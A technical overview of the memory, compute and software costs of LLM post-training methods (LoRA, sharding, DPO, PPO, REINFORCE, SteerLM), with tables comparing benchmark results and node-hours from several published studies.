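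*State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) reports training Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and rank-16 LoRA on one data-centre GPU, a 40 GB A100. Three epochs over about 4,000 preference pairs, with a limit of 2,048 tokens, took roughly six hours.

For bigger models, QLoRA also compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits, which reduces the 8B model's weights from 16 GB to about 4 GB. *SHARD* (2026) used LoRA for DPO on models of several sizes and switched to 4 bits for the 24B and 27B models, which made training slightly less accurate. Its 70B model needed four GPUs. At 4 bits, the weights of a 70B model alone take up 35 GB, more than the 24 or 32 GB of a typical high-end consumer card, although Hugging Face claims that QLoRA can fine-tune a model of that size on a single consumer GPU.

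### LoRA in the 70B SteerLM test

In 2024, Shen and colleagues measured LoRA's effect on SteerLM using Llama 2 70B with the HelpSteer and Open Assistant data. They applied LoRA at rank 32 to all attention layers.

| | Full training | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | 70 billion | 89 million |
| Minimum number of 80 GB GPUs | 32 | 8 |
| Relative speed per GPU | 1 | 5 |
| MT-Bench | 7.54 | 7.43 |

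If the speed per GPU stays the same, 8 GPUs with LoRA process the data 1.25 times as fast as 32 GPUs without it. The difference in quality is within the benchmark's noise, and it may not come from LoRA alone. Wang and colleagues published the 7.54 score for a full SteerLM model trained for nearly two epochs, while the LoRA model was trained for three.

The byte count underestimates the number of GPUs needed, with or without LoRA. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 70B model takes up 1,120 GB, which would fit on 14 GPUs. With LoRA it takes up about 141 GB, which would fit on two. Activations and temporary buffers also need memory, and a toolkit can't always split a model over an arbitrary number of GPUs, so two to four times the theoretical minimum is more realistic.

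The operation count also doesn't account for the fivefold speedup, since going from 6NT to 4NT should make training only 1.5 times as fast. Communication between GPUs probably explains part of the difference, because full training has to combine gradients for 70 billion parameters and LoRA for only 89 million. Fitting the model on fewer GPUs also reduces the time spent passing activations between them.

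### Whether LoRA matches full training

The SteerLM result is encouraging, but it comes from one model and a fairly small dataset. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* argues that LoRA has enough capacity for typical post-training datasets but falls behind when a dataset holds more information than the adapter can store. Most preference datasets are small enough to stay within that limit, though the datasets in large SFT runs might not be.

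In reinforcement learning for mathematics, *SRPO* (2026) reports that LoRA at rank 128 reached 97.8% of the accuracy of full training on AIME 2024, a difference of about half a problem in a 30-problem competition. GPU memory fell to between 27% and 34% of the original (the paper's text and a figure caption differ). This saving is much smaller than the saving in the byte count, presumably because activations and generation take up memory whether or not the weights are frozen.

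*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures, even when the resulting models score similarly. A team that chooses LoRA because of its benchmark scores should still test the abilities it cares about that the benchmark doesn't cover.

LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Hugging Face suggests about ten times the normal rate, which for DPO means 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> instead of 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. A fair comparison of the two methods has to account for this, because LoRA may learn less at the lower rate.

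### Smaller optimiser states

Teams that want to train all the weights can use an 8-bit optimiser, which stores each of Adam's running averages in one byte instead of four. This reduces the total from 16 bytes per weight to 10, plus a small amount for scaling factors.

*M+Adam* (2026) compares several less aggressive formats. One keeps the averages in 16 bits and the master copy in 32. The paper's total of 10 bytes for this format leaves out the 16-bit working copy of the weights, which raises it to 12 unless the software creates that copy one layer at a time. Another format stores everything in 16 bits, for a total of 8 bytes, and relies on stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that make the result correct on average. With the DPO learning rate from earlier, a change to a weight whose value is 0.01 would take effect less than 1% of the time, but when it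 did, it would be over 100 times as large as the calculated change.

| Storage | Bytes per trained parameter | SFT | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit gradients | 18 | 144 GB | 160 GB | 320 GB |
| Standard | 16 | 128 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| 16-bit averages | 12 | 96 GB | 112 GB | 224 GB |
| 8-bit averages | 10 | 80 GB | 96 GB | 192 GB |
| All 16-bit, stochastic rounding | 8 | 64 GB | 80 GB | 160 GB |

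Each of these formats saves twice as many gigabytes for PPO as for DPO because PPO trains two models instead of one, but PPO still needs about twice as much memory as DPO. None of the formats saves nearly as much memory as LoRA.

*BAdam* trains one block of layers at a time. Only the active block needs gradients and optimiser states, so memory falls to 2 + 16/D bytes per parameter, where D is the number of blocks. With one block for each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, that is about 20 GB. Unlike LoRA, BAdam eventually changes all the weights, so DPO still needs a separate reference model or stored log-probabilities.

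### Sharding

In ordinary data-parallel training, each GPU processes different examples but holds a complete copy of everything. The 8B model would need 128 GB on each GPU, more than an 80 GB card has, however many cards the team buys. ZeRO, the method that Rajbhandari and colleagues introduced in 2019, divides these copies among the GPUs, which is called sharding. It has three stages, for which *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (2023) gives the memory formulas:

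| Divided among the GPUs | Bytes per parameter on each of n GPUs | 8B model on 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 128 GB |
| Optimiser states and master copy | 4 + 12/n | 44 GB |
| Gradients as well | 2 + 14/n | 30 GB |
| Weights as well | 16/n | 16 GB |

With everything sharded over eight GPUs, DPO needs 18 GB on each and PPO needs 36 GB. The four PPO models therefore fit on a single node with 80 GB GPUs, with more than half of the memory left for activations and generation. For an 8B model, memory isn't a good reason to avoid PPO if the team already has such a node. At 70B, the same calculation gives 1,260 GB for DPO and 2,520 GB for PPO, so DPO needs at least 16 of these GPUs and PPO at least 32, before allowing for anything else.

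Sharding increases communication between GPUs. Without it, the eight GPUs only combine their gradients after each batch, and each GPU sends 28 GB. With the weights sharded as well, the GPUs collect the full weights for the forward pass (14 GB), collect them again for the backward pass (14 GB) and then divide up the combined gradients (14 GB), which brings the total to 42 GB per GPU, or 50% more. In DPO, a sharded reference model adds another 14 GB per batch, which a team can avoid by storing the reference model's log-probabilities.

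Fast links within a node make this traffic tolerable, but between nodes it can easily slow training. Rajbhandari and colleagues found a similar problem with model parallelism, which splits each layer over several GPUs. When they spread a 40-billion-parameter model over two nodes this way, the GPUs ran at less than 5% of their peak speed.

Sharded weights are particularly awkward for PPO and GRPO because generating each token needs the whole model. According to Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage*, its software temporarily gathers the weights on one GPU for generation, and a very large model can exceed that GPU's memory. Users can turn off the gathering and accept slower generation. If they run a separate generation engine, they can move its weights and cache to CPU memory during training, but moving them back takes time.

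### Long sequences

Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that training the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on batches of 32 sequences of about 1,000 tokens takes roughly 60 GB for activations, although the weights take only 3 GB. Activation checkpointing reduces the 60 GB to about 8 GB by storing only some of the activations and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. This requires about 33% more computation, because it adds a second forward pass (2NT) to the 6NT of training.

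Hugging Face's library uses checkpointing by default. Full training then takes 8NT per response in SFT, 20NT per pair in DPO and 26NT per response in PPO.

Even with checkpointing, activation memory grows with the number of tokens in a batch. Suppose each GPU trains on eight DPO pairs with 1,024 tokens per sequence, the default settings in Hugging Face's library, for a total of 16,384 tokens. Storing the input to each of the model's 32 layers takes 4.3 GB, and the logits (32-bit numbers, for a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens) take 8.4 GB. With 4,096 tokens per sequence, these figures rise to 17 and 34 GB, and the logits alone need more memory than the reference model.

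Software can avoid holding all the logits at once by calculating the loss in small chunks. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Hugging Face measured about 30% lower peak memory on one GPU and up to 50% lower on four, at about the same training speed. Chunking is now the default for SFT, so SteerLM's policy stage benefits automatically, but it doesn't work with LoRA.

*Liger Kernel* is a set of GPU programs that includes one for the DPO loss. In its developers' benchmark with Llama 3 8B on eight A100s, Hugging Face's code ran out of memory at about 4,000 tokens of context without Liger and reached 16,000 with it. The developers also claim memory savings of up to 80% for preference losses. Users of Hugging Face's library can't combine Liger with stored reference log-probabilities. Stored values make more sense for short responses, and Liger for long ones.

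Generation also needs a KV cache, which takes up about 131 KB per token for Llama 3.1 8B. The cache would take up 8.4 GB for 128 responses of 500 tokens, and 168 GB for 128 reasoning responses of 10,000 tokens, which is more than the policy's weights, gradients and optimiser states combined. DPO and SteerLM don't need this cache during training.

Long sequences also break the 6NT rule, which ignores the work of comparing each token with the others in its sequence. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) includes this work in its formula for training operations:

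$$C = 6T\big[L(4d^2 + 2Sd + 3dh) + dV\big]$$

L is the number of layers, d the width of the model, h the width of its feed-forward layers, V the size of the vocabulary, S the length of the sequence and T the total number of training tokens. Only the term 2Sd depends on sequence length. For the 8B model, with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, it adds 3% to the operations at 1,000 tokens, 13% at 4,000 and 105% at 32,000. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* uses a term half as large, which fits models where each token attends only to earlier ones. With either term, the simple rule is fine for chat data, but its estimate is much too low for long reasoning traces.

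Padding can waste more computation than attention does. GPUs process a batch as a rectangle, so software pads shorter sequences with empty tokens to match the longest. If one response in a batch of 16 has 1,000 tokens and the others have 200, the GPU processes 16,000 tokens to learn from 4,000. NVIDIA's *Sequence Packing and Dynamic Batching* describes a mix of many short sequences and a few very long ones as common in both SFT and reinforcement learning data. SFT software can pack several examples into one row, so SteerLM can avoid most of the waste. Hugging Face's DPO code can join the batch into one long sequence without padding, but this requires a compatible attention implementation and is off by default.

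Cutting off long sequences also saves memory, but it can remove the part of a response that the preference was based on. Hugging Face's DPO code keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of the prompt and response combined unless the user raises the limit. With a 900-token prompt, DPO would compare only the first 124 tokens of each response.

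## Measured comparisons of quality and cost

The most useful evidence on relative model quality, which operation counts don't measure, comes from studies that start from the same model and human judgements and change only the training method. Several appeared in 2024, and their results differ on whether PPO is better than DPO and how many more resources it needs.

### DPO, PPO and SteerLM on the same base model

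The HelpSteer2 study of 2024 is the one that includes SteerLM. Wang and colleagues started from Llama 3 70B and ran SFT on Daring Anteater, a set of 100,000 conversations of which about 93% are synthetic. They then trained the following models:

- **DPO** continued from the SFT model for seven epochs, on the 7,221 pairs made from the HelpSteer2 ratings.
- **Iterative DPO** continued from the DPO model. It wrote ten responses to each of 20,000 Daring Anteater prompts, and the reward model's favourite and least favourite formed a new pair.
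- **PPO** continued from the SFT model, using the HelpSteer2 prompts and a 70B reward model trained on the HelpSteer2 ratings.
- **SteerLM** trained on Daring Anteater with attribute strings from the same reward model, and SteerLM 2.0 continued from there for two iterations.

| Model | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.96 | 60.3% | 32.9% | 39.6% |
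| DPO | 8.04 | 63.2% | 30.7% | 41.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 63.3% | 29.2% | 42.5% |
| PPO | 8.13 | 56.3% | 33.2% | 39.9% |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 59.2% | 31.1% | 39.3% |
| SteerLM 2.0 | 8.28 | 59.1% | 29.9% | 39.1% |

No method scores best on every benchmark. SteerLM 2.0 has the best MT-Bench score but the worst Arena Hard score, and iterative DPO leads on Arena Hard but comes last on AlpacaEval. Many of the gaps are also too small to support a firm ranking. The standard error on AlpacaEval is about 1.4 points, and the 95% intervals on Arena Hard extend a little over two points either way, so even the first- and last-place intervals there overlap. On MT-Bench, DPO's gain over SFT (0.08) and SteerLM's lead over PPO (0.04) are smaller than the 0.11 that Shen and colleagues treat as noise, but SteerLM 2.0's lead over DPO (0.24) is larger.

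MT-Bench is the least trustworthy column, because the researchers also used it to choose which checkpoint of each model to keep. They evaluated the DPO model every 25 steps and the PPO model every 4, which gives about 16 candidates per run. If each candidate's score had random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest-scoring of 16 equally good checkpoints would score about 0.09 too high. This selection probably raised every method's score, so it affects the size of the gains more than the ranking. SteerLM's developers also ran the whole test. They say they tuned the models as well as their compute allowed, and warn that the scores may not be the best each method can achieve.

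PPO's drop of four points on TruthfulQA looks real. This test measures how much probability a model gives to the true answers among several options, on topics about which people often hold false beliefs. Wang and colleagues suspect that the HelpSteer2 prompts contain too few multiple-choice questions to stop the policy from drifting on that format. If so, the lower score may be a poor measure of how truthful PPO's ordinary answers are. DPO's gain plausibly comes from the data. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, so the more helpful response is usually also the more correct one.

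Their explanation for SteerLM's success on MT-Bench is less convincing. Many MT-Bench questions contain several requirements, and they argue that SteerLM learns to satisfy these by comparing ten responses to the same prompt. But only SteerLM 2.0 does that. The original SteerLM learns from single responses, and it already scored higher than DPO and PPO.

The choice of SFT data had a much larger effect than any of these methods. Wang and colleagues repeated SFT and SteerLM with the older Open Assistant conversations:

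| SFT data | SFT, MT-Bench | SteerLM, MT-Bench | SFT, Arena Hard | SteerLM, Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 6.75 | 7.44 | 9.8% | 19.2% |
| Daring Anteater | 7.96 | 8.17 | 39.6% | 39.3% |

Switching the dataset to Daring Anteater raised the SFT model's MT-Bench score by 1.21, nearly four times the largest gain from any later training. SteerLM's MT-Bench gain shrank from 0.69 to 0.21, and its gain on Arena Hard disappeared. A strong model wrote most of Daring Anteater, so nearly all of its responses are good, and a model has less to learn from the attribute strings. SteerLM therefore seems most useful to a team whose data varies in quality.

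These MT-Bench scores can't be compared with those of Zephyr or the first HelpSteer model, because the judge changed from GPT-4 to GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-4 had also generated the reference answers for the questions on mathematics, coding and reasoning, and 13 of the 30 were wrong. With GPT-4-Turbo and corrected references, scores for ten models fell by 0.8 on average and followed the votes on Chatbot Arena more closely. The score for the SteerLM version of Llama 2 70B fell from 7.54 to 6.57.

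### What the HelpSteer2 runs cost

The study gives its compute in node-hours, where one node-hour is a server with eight H100 GPUs used for an hour. PPO was the cheapest way to continue from the SFT model:

| Method | SFT | Reward model | Policy training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | – | 64 | about 128 | about 192 |
| PPO | 128 | 64 | 32 | 224 |
| DPO | 128 | – | 128 | 256 |
| Iterative DPO | 128 | 64 | 656 | 848 |
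| SteerLM 2.0 | 128 | 64 | 1,184 | 1,376 |

(The figure for the original SteerLM is an estimate. With Open Assistant, SteerLM and SFT each took 64 node-hours, so SteerLM on Daring Anteater should take about as long as SFT did. It trains from the base model, so it doesn't need a separate SFT stage.)

PPO used a quarter of DPO's node-hours because it processed far fewer examples. DPO processed about 50,500 pairs (seven epochs over 7,221 pairs), while PPO processed about 8,200 responses. The operation counts in the previous section imply that DPO should need about 4.5 times as much compute. The actual ratio of 4 is close, but this is partly luck because the counts don't include how slowly models generate text. At the speed Shen and colleagues measured for the same kind of run, 64 PPO steps would take only about 11 node-hours. The other 21 node-hours PPO used may have gone to start-up, saving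 checkpoints or a slower version of the software.

The two methods that used the most compute each generated 200,000 responses per round, and the researchers note that they did most of this with unoptimised software. Both totals are consistent with 128 node-hours for the first stage and 528 for each later round; iterative DPO had one later round and SteerLM 2.0 had two. A later round therefore works out to 76 GPU-seconds per response, including scoring and training. Shen and colleagues needed about 18 GPU-seconds to generate a response with the fast inference engine that the PPO run used, so a round of generation would take about 124 node-hours. Generation for SteerLM 2.0's two rounds would still use nearly eight times as much compute as the entire PPO run.

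The extra rounds of iterative DPO do not seem worth the compute. Iterative DPO used 528 node-hours and raised scores by 0.05 on MT-Bench and 0.7 points on Arena Hard, but its AlpacaEval score fell by 1.5 points. All of these changes are within the margin of error.

### DPO and PPO on five datasets

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared DPO and PPO on five datasets, because a single dataset can easily favour one method. They started from Tulu 2 13B, an open SFT model based on Llama 2. For each dataset, they trained one model with DPO and another with PPO, and the PPO model used a 13B reward model trained on the same pairs. The scores below are averages over tests of factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

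| Dataset | Source of the judgements | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | votes on a question-and-answer site | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | votes by visitors | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | paid annotators | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | a language model | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | a language model | 61.0 | 62.2 |

The starting model scored 56.8. PPO beat DPO in every comparison, by an average of 0.7 points. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level but small compared with the effect of the data. DPO trained on UltraFeedback scored higher than PPO trained on any of the other four datasets, so a team with a fixed amount of effort should probably improve its data before replacing DPO with PPO.

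The differences on individual abilities are larger than the average difference. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding, 2.3 higher on safety and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. The coding gain appears in all five datasets. The safety gain comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose voters seem to have preferred more toxic answers. DPO training on those votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3, and PPO training lowered it to 79.4. On the other datasets, the two methods' safety scores differ by less than a point. Most of the reasoning gain comes from Nectar.

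Ivison and colleagues also noticed that the PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning before answering a mathematics problem, even without an example to follow. This may explain part of the gain in reasoning. DPO can make such answers more likely only if they appear among its chosen responses, while PPO can reinforce them whenever the policy writes one and the reward model scores it highly.

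The same pattern held with a newer base model. After SFT, Llama 3 8B averaged 61.3. DPO raised this to 64.1, PPO with an 8B reward model to 64.9 and PPO with a 70B reward model to 65.8. (The text of the paper says that DPO did better than PPO here, but its table of results has PPO ahead.)

### DPO against PPO and REINFORCE with a better reward model

NVIDIA repeated its own comparison a few months after HelpSteer2 and got a clearer result. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released a second kind of label for the HelpSteer2 responses. Annotators had rated each response separately, but they had also marked one response in each pair as slightly better, better or much better than the other. Removing near-ties and pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed left 6,766 pairs for training.

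The researchers used the strength of each preference in two variants of DPO. If m is 1, 2 or 3 for the three levels of strength, and Δ is the difference between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the losses are

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

The margin version requires a wider reward gap, Δ, when the preference is stronger. The scaled version gives stronger preferences more weight, as if they appeared two or three times in the data. The two differed less than their formulas suggest because both runs used a β of 0.001, which keeps Δ close to zero. The margin version then gives pairs gradient weights of about 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, from the weakest preference to the strongest, so it hardly separates them. The scaled version gives the strongest preferences three times the weight of the weakest.

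All the models started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be an assistant. PPO training ran twice, the second time from the best checkpoint of the first. REINFORCE training sampled four responses per prompt and used the leave-one-out baseline in place of a critic.

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena Hard | Average length in characters | Node-hours |
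|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1% | 55.7% | 1,729 | – |
| DPO | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8% | 1,502 | 16 |
| Margin DPO | 8.58 | 41.1% | 52.6% | 1,497 | – |
| Scaled DPO | 8.74 | 41.0% | 52.9% | 1,515 | – |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8% | 58.6% | 1,843 | 50 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6% | 85.0% | 2,200 | 64 |

No version of DPO beat PPO or REINFORCE on any benchmark, although scaled DPO tied with PPO on MT-Bench. PPO's lead over DPO was modest. REINFORCE's lead was much larger, and far outside the margin of error on both AlpacaEval and Arena Hard.

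Length could account for part of REINFORCE's lead, because its answers were 46% longer than ordinary DPO's. But REINFORCE also led DPO by more than 16 points on length-corrected AlpacaEval, so length is unlikely to explain all of it. The longer answers were at least sometimes better. When asked how many times r appears in "strawberry", only the REINFORCE model spelled the word out and counted three, while the DPO and PPO models answered two. REINFORCE training left scores on general knowledge and school mathematics within a point of the starting model's.

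Training the reward model adds 32 node-hours to both online methods: 24 for a first version that predicts helpfulness ratings and 8 to continue training it on the preference pairs. A PPO run then comes to 82 node-hours and a REINFORCE run to 96, five to six times as many as a DPO run.

The gains in the MT-Bench column, at least 0.36 for every model, are again suspect because the researchers used the benchmark to select checkpoints. On Arena Hard, all three DPO models scored about three points lower than the model they started from. The intervals overlap, so DPO may not have made the model worse, but there is no sign that it improved the model on these harder prompts.

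### How much depends on the reward model

In the same study, Wang and colleagues repeated both DPO and PPO with the older HelpSteer2 ratings, which helps test why PPO did better this time. DPO trained on pairs derived from the ratings, and PPO used the reward model from the first study.

| Human data | DPO, AlpacaEval | PPO, AlpacaEval | DPO, Arena Hard | PPO, Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 ratings | 32.6% | 38.2% | 47.7% | 49.3% |
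| Direct preferences | 40.4% | 43.8% | 52.8% | 58.6% |

Better data helped both methods by several points. PPO with the older reward model scored lower on Arena Hard than DPO with the newer preferences. A comparison between a team's best DPO run and PPO with a mediocre reward model could therefore easily favour DPO. Of the four models, only PPO with the newer reward model scored higher on Arena Hard than the starting model (55.7%).

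The two reward models differ in their human data, but the newer one also started from a newer base model and was trained on the old ratings before the preferences. The effect of each change is unknown.

A reward model with a higher benchmark score doesn't always produce a better policy. Ivison and colleagues trained four reward models that differed in size and training data, then used each one to train the 13B policy with PPO.

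| Reward model | RewardBench | Policy, GSM8K | Policy, average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture of datasets | 79.8 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture of datasets | 73.9 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The mixture raised the 13B reward model's RewardBench score by almost 19 points but slightly lowered the scores of the policy trained with it. The larger UltraFeedback reward model improved results almost only in mathematics. A team with limited hardware can use the 13B model, which is nearly as good and takes far less compute to run.

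In HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), the third study in NVIDIA's series, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct using leave-one-out REINFORCE with three different reward models. They did not run DPO or PPO, citing REINFORCE's large lead in the previous study. RM-Bench and JudgeBench are harder successors to RewardBench, and WildBench scores answers to about 1,000 varied requests from real users.

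| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Policy, MT-Bench | Policy, Arena Hard | Policy, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 8.29 | 62.4% | 52.5 |
| Best one from 2024 | 70.7% | 66.9% | 9.04 | 80.7% | 58.9 |
| New, English data | 79.9% | 73.7% | 9.24 | 87.0% | 60.0 |
| New, multilingual data | 82.4% | 69.4% | 8.81 | 69.8% | 55.5 |

The reward model with the highest RM-Bench score produced the weakest of the three policies, and the one with the lowest score produced the second best. This may be partly because each policy was trained on the prompts from its own reward model's data. The multilingual policy was trained on requests in Chinese, Korean, French and other languages, which is poor preparation for benchmarks largely in English.

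Another possible reason is the English model's preference for longer answers. When both answers were short, both new reward models chose the correct one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model's only to 78.3%. RM-Bench penalises a preference for length, so the multilingual model did well on it. The models that judge chat benchmarks often share that preference, so a policy that learned it from the English reward model could score highly. If so, some of the gain from 62.4% to 87.0% reflects the judge's preference for length rather than greater usefulness to users.

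These results show that it is hard to predict how good a PPO or REINFORCE run will be from the reward model's test scores. A team has to train the policy and evaluate it to find out, an expense that DPO avoids.

### Fresh responses and the choice of task

Reward models also let online training use prompts for which nobody has judged any responses. Ivison and colleagues tested this with mathematics. PPO training on the GSM8K training problems with a 70B reward model raised the policy's accuracy on the test problems from 46% to 62%. The best result with UltraFeedback's general prompts was 58%. To use the GSM8K problems, DPO would need two judged responses to each.

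The benefit of new prompts depends on whether the reward model can accurately score responses to them. With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, every set of mathematics prompts gave a lower GSM8K score than UltraFeedback's own prompts. Mixing mathematics and coding prompts into the general ones did not improve the overall average either. With Llama 3 8B, it lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9 and the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6, although only the prompts had changed and the training settings were the same.

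Offline pairs work worst when they come from a model unlike the policy. Ivison and colleagues describe a separate study by Xu and colleagues in which DPO performed poorly on such data. PPO and a partly online version of DPO both did better, which suggests that fresh responses matter more than the PPO algorithm. Fresh responses don't guarantee a gain, however, since iterative DPO hardly improved on ordinary DPO in the HelpSteer2 experiment. But that experiment used the weaker of NVIDIA's two 2024 reward models as its judge, and the later study didn't repeat it with the better one.

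In Wang and colleagues' runs, REINFORCE reached much higher rewards than PPO. Both methods had online data, so that can't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues suspect PPO's critic, whose errors can make the updates biased and unstable, whereas REINFORCE's leave-one-out baseline is unbiased. However, REINFORCE also generated four times as many responses per step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the critic's effect. Still, the result shows that PPO in the older comparisons does not represent the best that online training can do.

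### Run times and the cost of tuning

The developers of Tulu 3, the successor to the models that Ivison and colleagues trained, also compared the two methods in 2024 and got similar scores. Their PPO run took about 28 hours on two nodes and their DPO run about 4 hours on one, so PPO used 14 times as many node-hours. Across three studies, the relative cost of PPO varies by a factor of more than 50:

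| Study | DPO, node-hours | PPO, node-hours | PPO relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 128 | 32 | 0.25 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 16 | 50 | 3.1 |
| Tulu 3 | 4 | 56 | 14 |

The table covers policy training only. The number of examples explains much of the difference between the first two rows. In the second study, DPO trained on about 13,500 pairs in two epochs, and PPO's selected checkpoints had seen about 13,600 responses. With these nearly equal numbers, PPO took about three times as long as DPO, though by the earlier count it needed only 1.4 times as many operations. Slow generation would account for roughly that gap. The threefold ratio is probably the best single estimate of PPO's training time relative to DPO's for a 70B model with good software. It slightly overstates the time per response, because the first PPO round continued well past its selected checkpoint.

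The node-hours also cover only the final runs. NVIDIA's researchers first searched for good settings, most extensively for PPO because it was the most sensitive to them. The last column below assumes that they tried every combination and that each attempt took as many node-hours as the final run.

| Method | Learning rates | KL penalties | Batch sizes | Combinations | Node-hours for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
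| DPO | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 96 |
| REINFORCE | 4 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 512 |
| PPO | 5 | 5 | 3 | 75 | 3,750 |

The real totals were probably lower, since a team can stop a bad run early. Even so, tuning could raise PPO's cost from three times that of DPO to about 40 times. PPO was also so unstable that the researchers saved a checkpoint every two steps to catch a good one. REINFORCE gave the best result with only a small search, so its advantage didn't come from more tuning.

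Tuning is a plausible reason why Tulu 3 found no clear benefit from PPO while the other two groups did. A team that can afford only a few PPO runs may not find the settings that make PPO better than DPO. The expected gain is also small. It was 0.7 points in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, and a somewhat worse learning rate could easily cancel that out.

### Comparisons at equal compute

These studies gave the methods equal human data but not equal compute, so DPO might have caught up if it had been able to use as much compute as the other methods. The HelpSteer2-Preference figures allow a rough check. One REINFORCE run with its reward model took 96 node-hours, the same as DPO's whole search over six settings. The best of those DPO models scored 52.8% on Arena Hard, and the REINFORCE model scored 85.0%. The comparison slightly favours REINFORCE, because its settings also came from a search,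 which the 96 node-hours exclude. But training DPO for longer would have helped little, since HelpSteer2-Preference tried a third epoch and found two to be best.

Which method does better can depend on the model's size. In Li's 2026 experiment, GRPO did better than the offline methods with a 1.5-billion-parameter model but not with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. A large model that already follows instructions well, such as Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, produces far more good answers for online training to reinforce than a small model does.

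None of the comparisons in this section includes SPIN. Shen and colleagues trained models with both SPIN and SteerLM in 2024, but their SteerLM model had ten times as many parameters, so the scores don't show which method is better. Both methods can learn from an ordinary SFT dataset, so a direct comparison would be easy to set up.

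## Software, tuning and adoption by developers

Benchmark scores and GPU-hours don't measure much of the work a method requires, such as building the software, finding settings that work and noticing when a run has gone wrong. PPO needs several models and a text-generation engine working together for the whole run, while DPO, SteerLM and SPIN consist of jobs that each resemble SFT or ordinary inference.

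### The parts each method needs

| Method | Human labels | Scoring model | Generation in batches | Generation inside the training loop | Weight transfer to an inference engine | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | preference pairs | no | once, or never with a public dataset | no | no | no |
| Iterative DPO | pairs or ratings | yes | every round | no | between rounds | no |
| SteerLM | ratings | yes | only for bootstrapping | no | only for bootstrapping | no |
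| SteerLM 2.0 | ratings | yes | every round | no | between rounds | no |
| SPIN | none, but it needs written answers | no | every round | no | between rounds | no |
| PPO | preference pairs | yes | no | yes | every step | yes |
| GRPO | none if a program checks the answers | a program or a reward model | no | yes | every step | no |

A language model can provide the preference labels instead of people, as GPT-4 did for Zephyr. A team can also run PPO without a separate inference engine, but generation is then several times slower.

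PPO takes more configuration than SFT in the example commands of OpenRLHF, an open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models. The SFT command sets 20 options and the PPO command sets 41. Fourteen of the PPO options divide the GPUs among the four models and vLLM, a widely used inference engine, or control how they share memory. In this example, everything runs on the same eight GPUs. vLLM can use up to half of each GPU's memory, and it releases that memory while the policy trains.

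Software with more parts also needs more maintenance. Users of verl, a reinforcement learning library that ByteDance helped to develop, are advised to avoid the 0.7 versions of vLLM because their bugs can cause out-of-memory errors or make a run fail. Version 0.10.2 of OpenRLHF reorganised all the command-line options, so older scripts need changes. DPO software changes too, but a team using it has fewer programs to keep compatible.

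### Generation between rounds

Iterative DPO, SteerLM 2.0 and SPIN generate a lot of text, but a round is still a chain of separate jobs:

1. An inference engine loads the latest checkpoint and writes responses to a file.
2. A scorer rates the responses, or a short script pairs them with the dataset's answers.
3. The training software reads the resulting file and produces the next checkpoint.

If the second job crashes, the team reruns only that job. The jobs can run on different machines, at different times and with incompatible software versions. People can also read the file before training starts. They might find that a tenth of the responses are empty, or that the scorer nearly always picked the longer response, and fix the problem without wasting a training run.

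When responses are generated during training, the policy, the generation engine and the scorer must all run at once. A failure in one can stop the others, though OpenRLHF can resume a run from a saved checkpoint. Mistakes are also harder to trace, because a faulty reward changes the policy, which changes the next responses. By the time someone notices a problem, its cause may be hundreds of steps back.

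The loop also adds a numerical problem, because the engine and the training software use different GPU programs that compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. PPO's ratio ρ can therefore differ from 1 before the policy has changed. OpenRLHF offers several corrections, one of which drops a token when the training software's probability divided by the engine's falls outside a band such as 0.5 to 5. If the engine gave a token a probability of 0.02 and the training software gives it 0.005, the ratio is 0.25 and the token has no effect on the update.

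A tokeniser can also split the same text in more than one way. If the engine passes text to the training software, the software may score different tokens from the ones the policy generated, so OpenRLHF passes the tokens themselves. DPO and SPIN avoid both problems because the training software computes every log-probability in the loss and needs only text from the engine.

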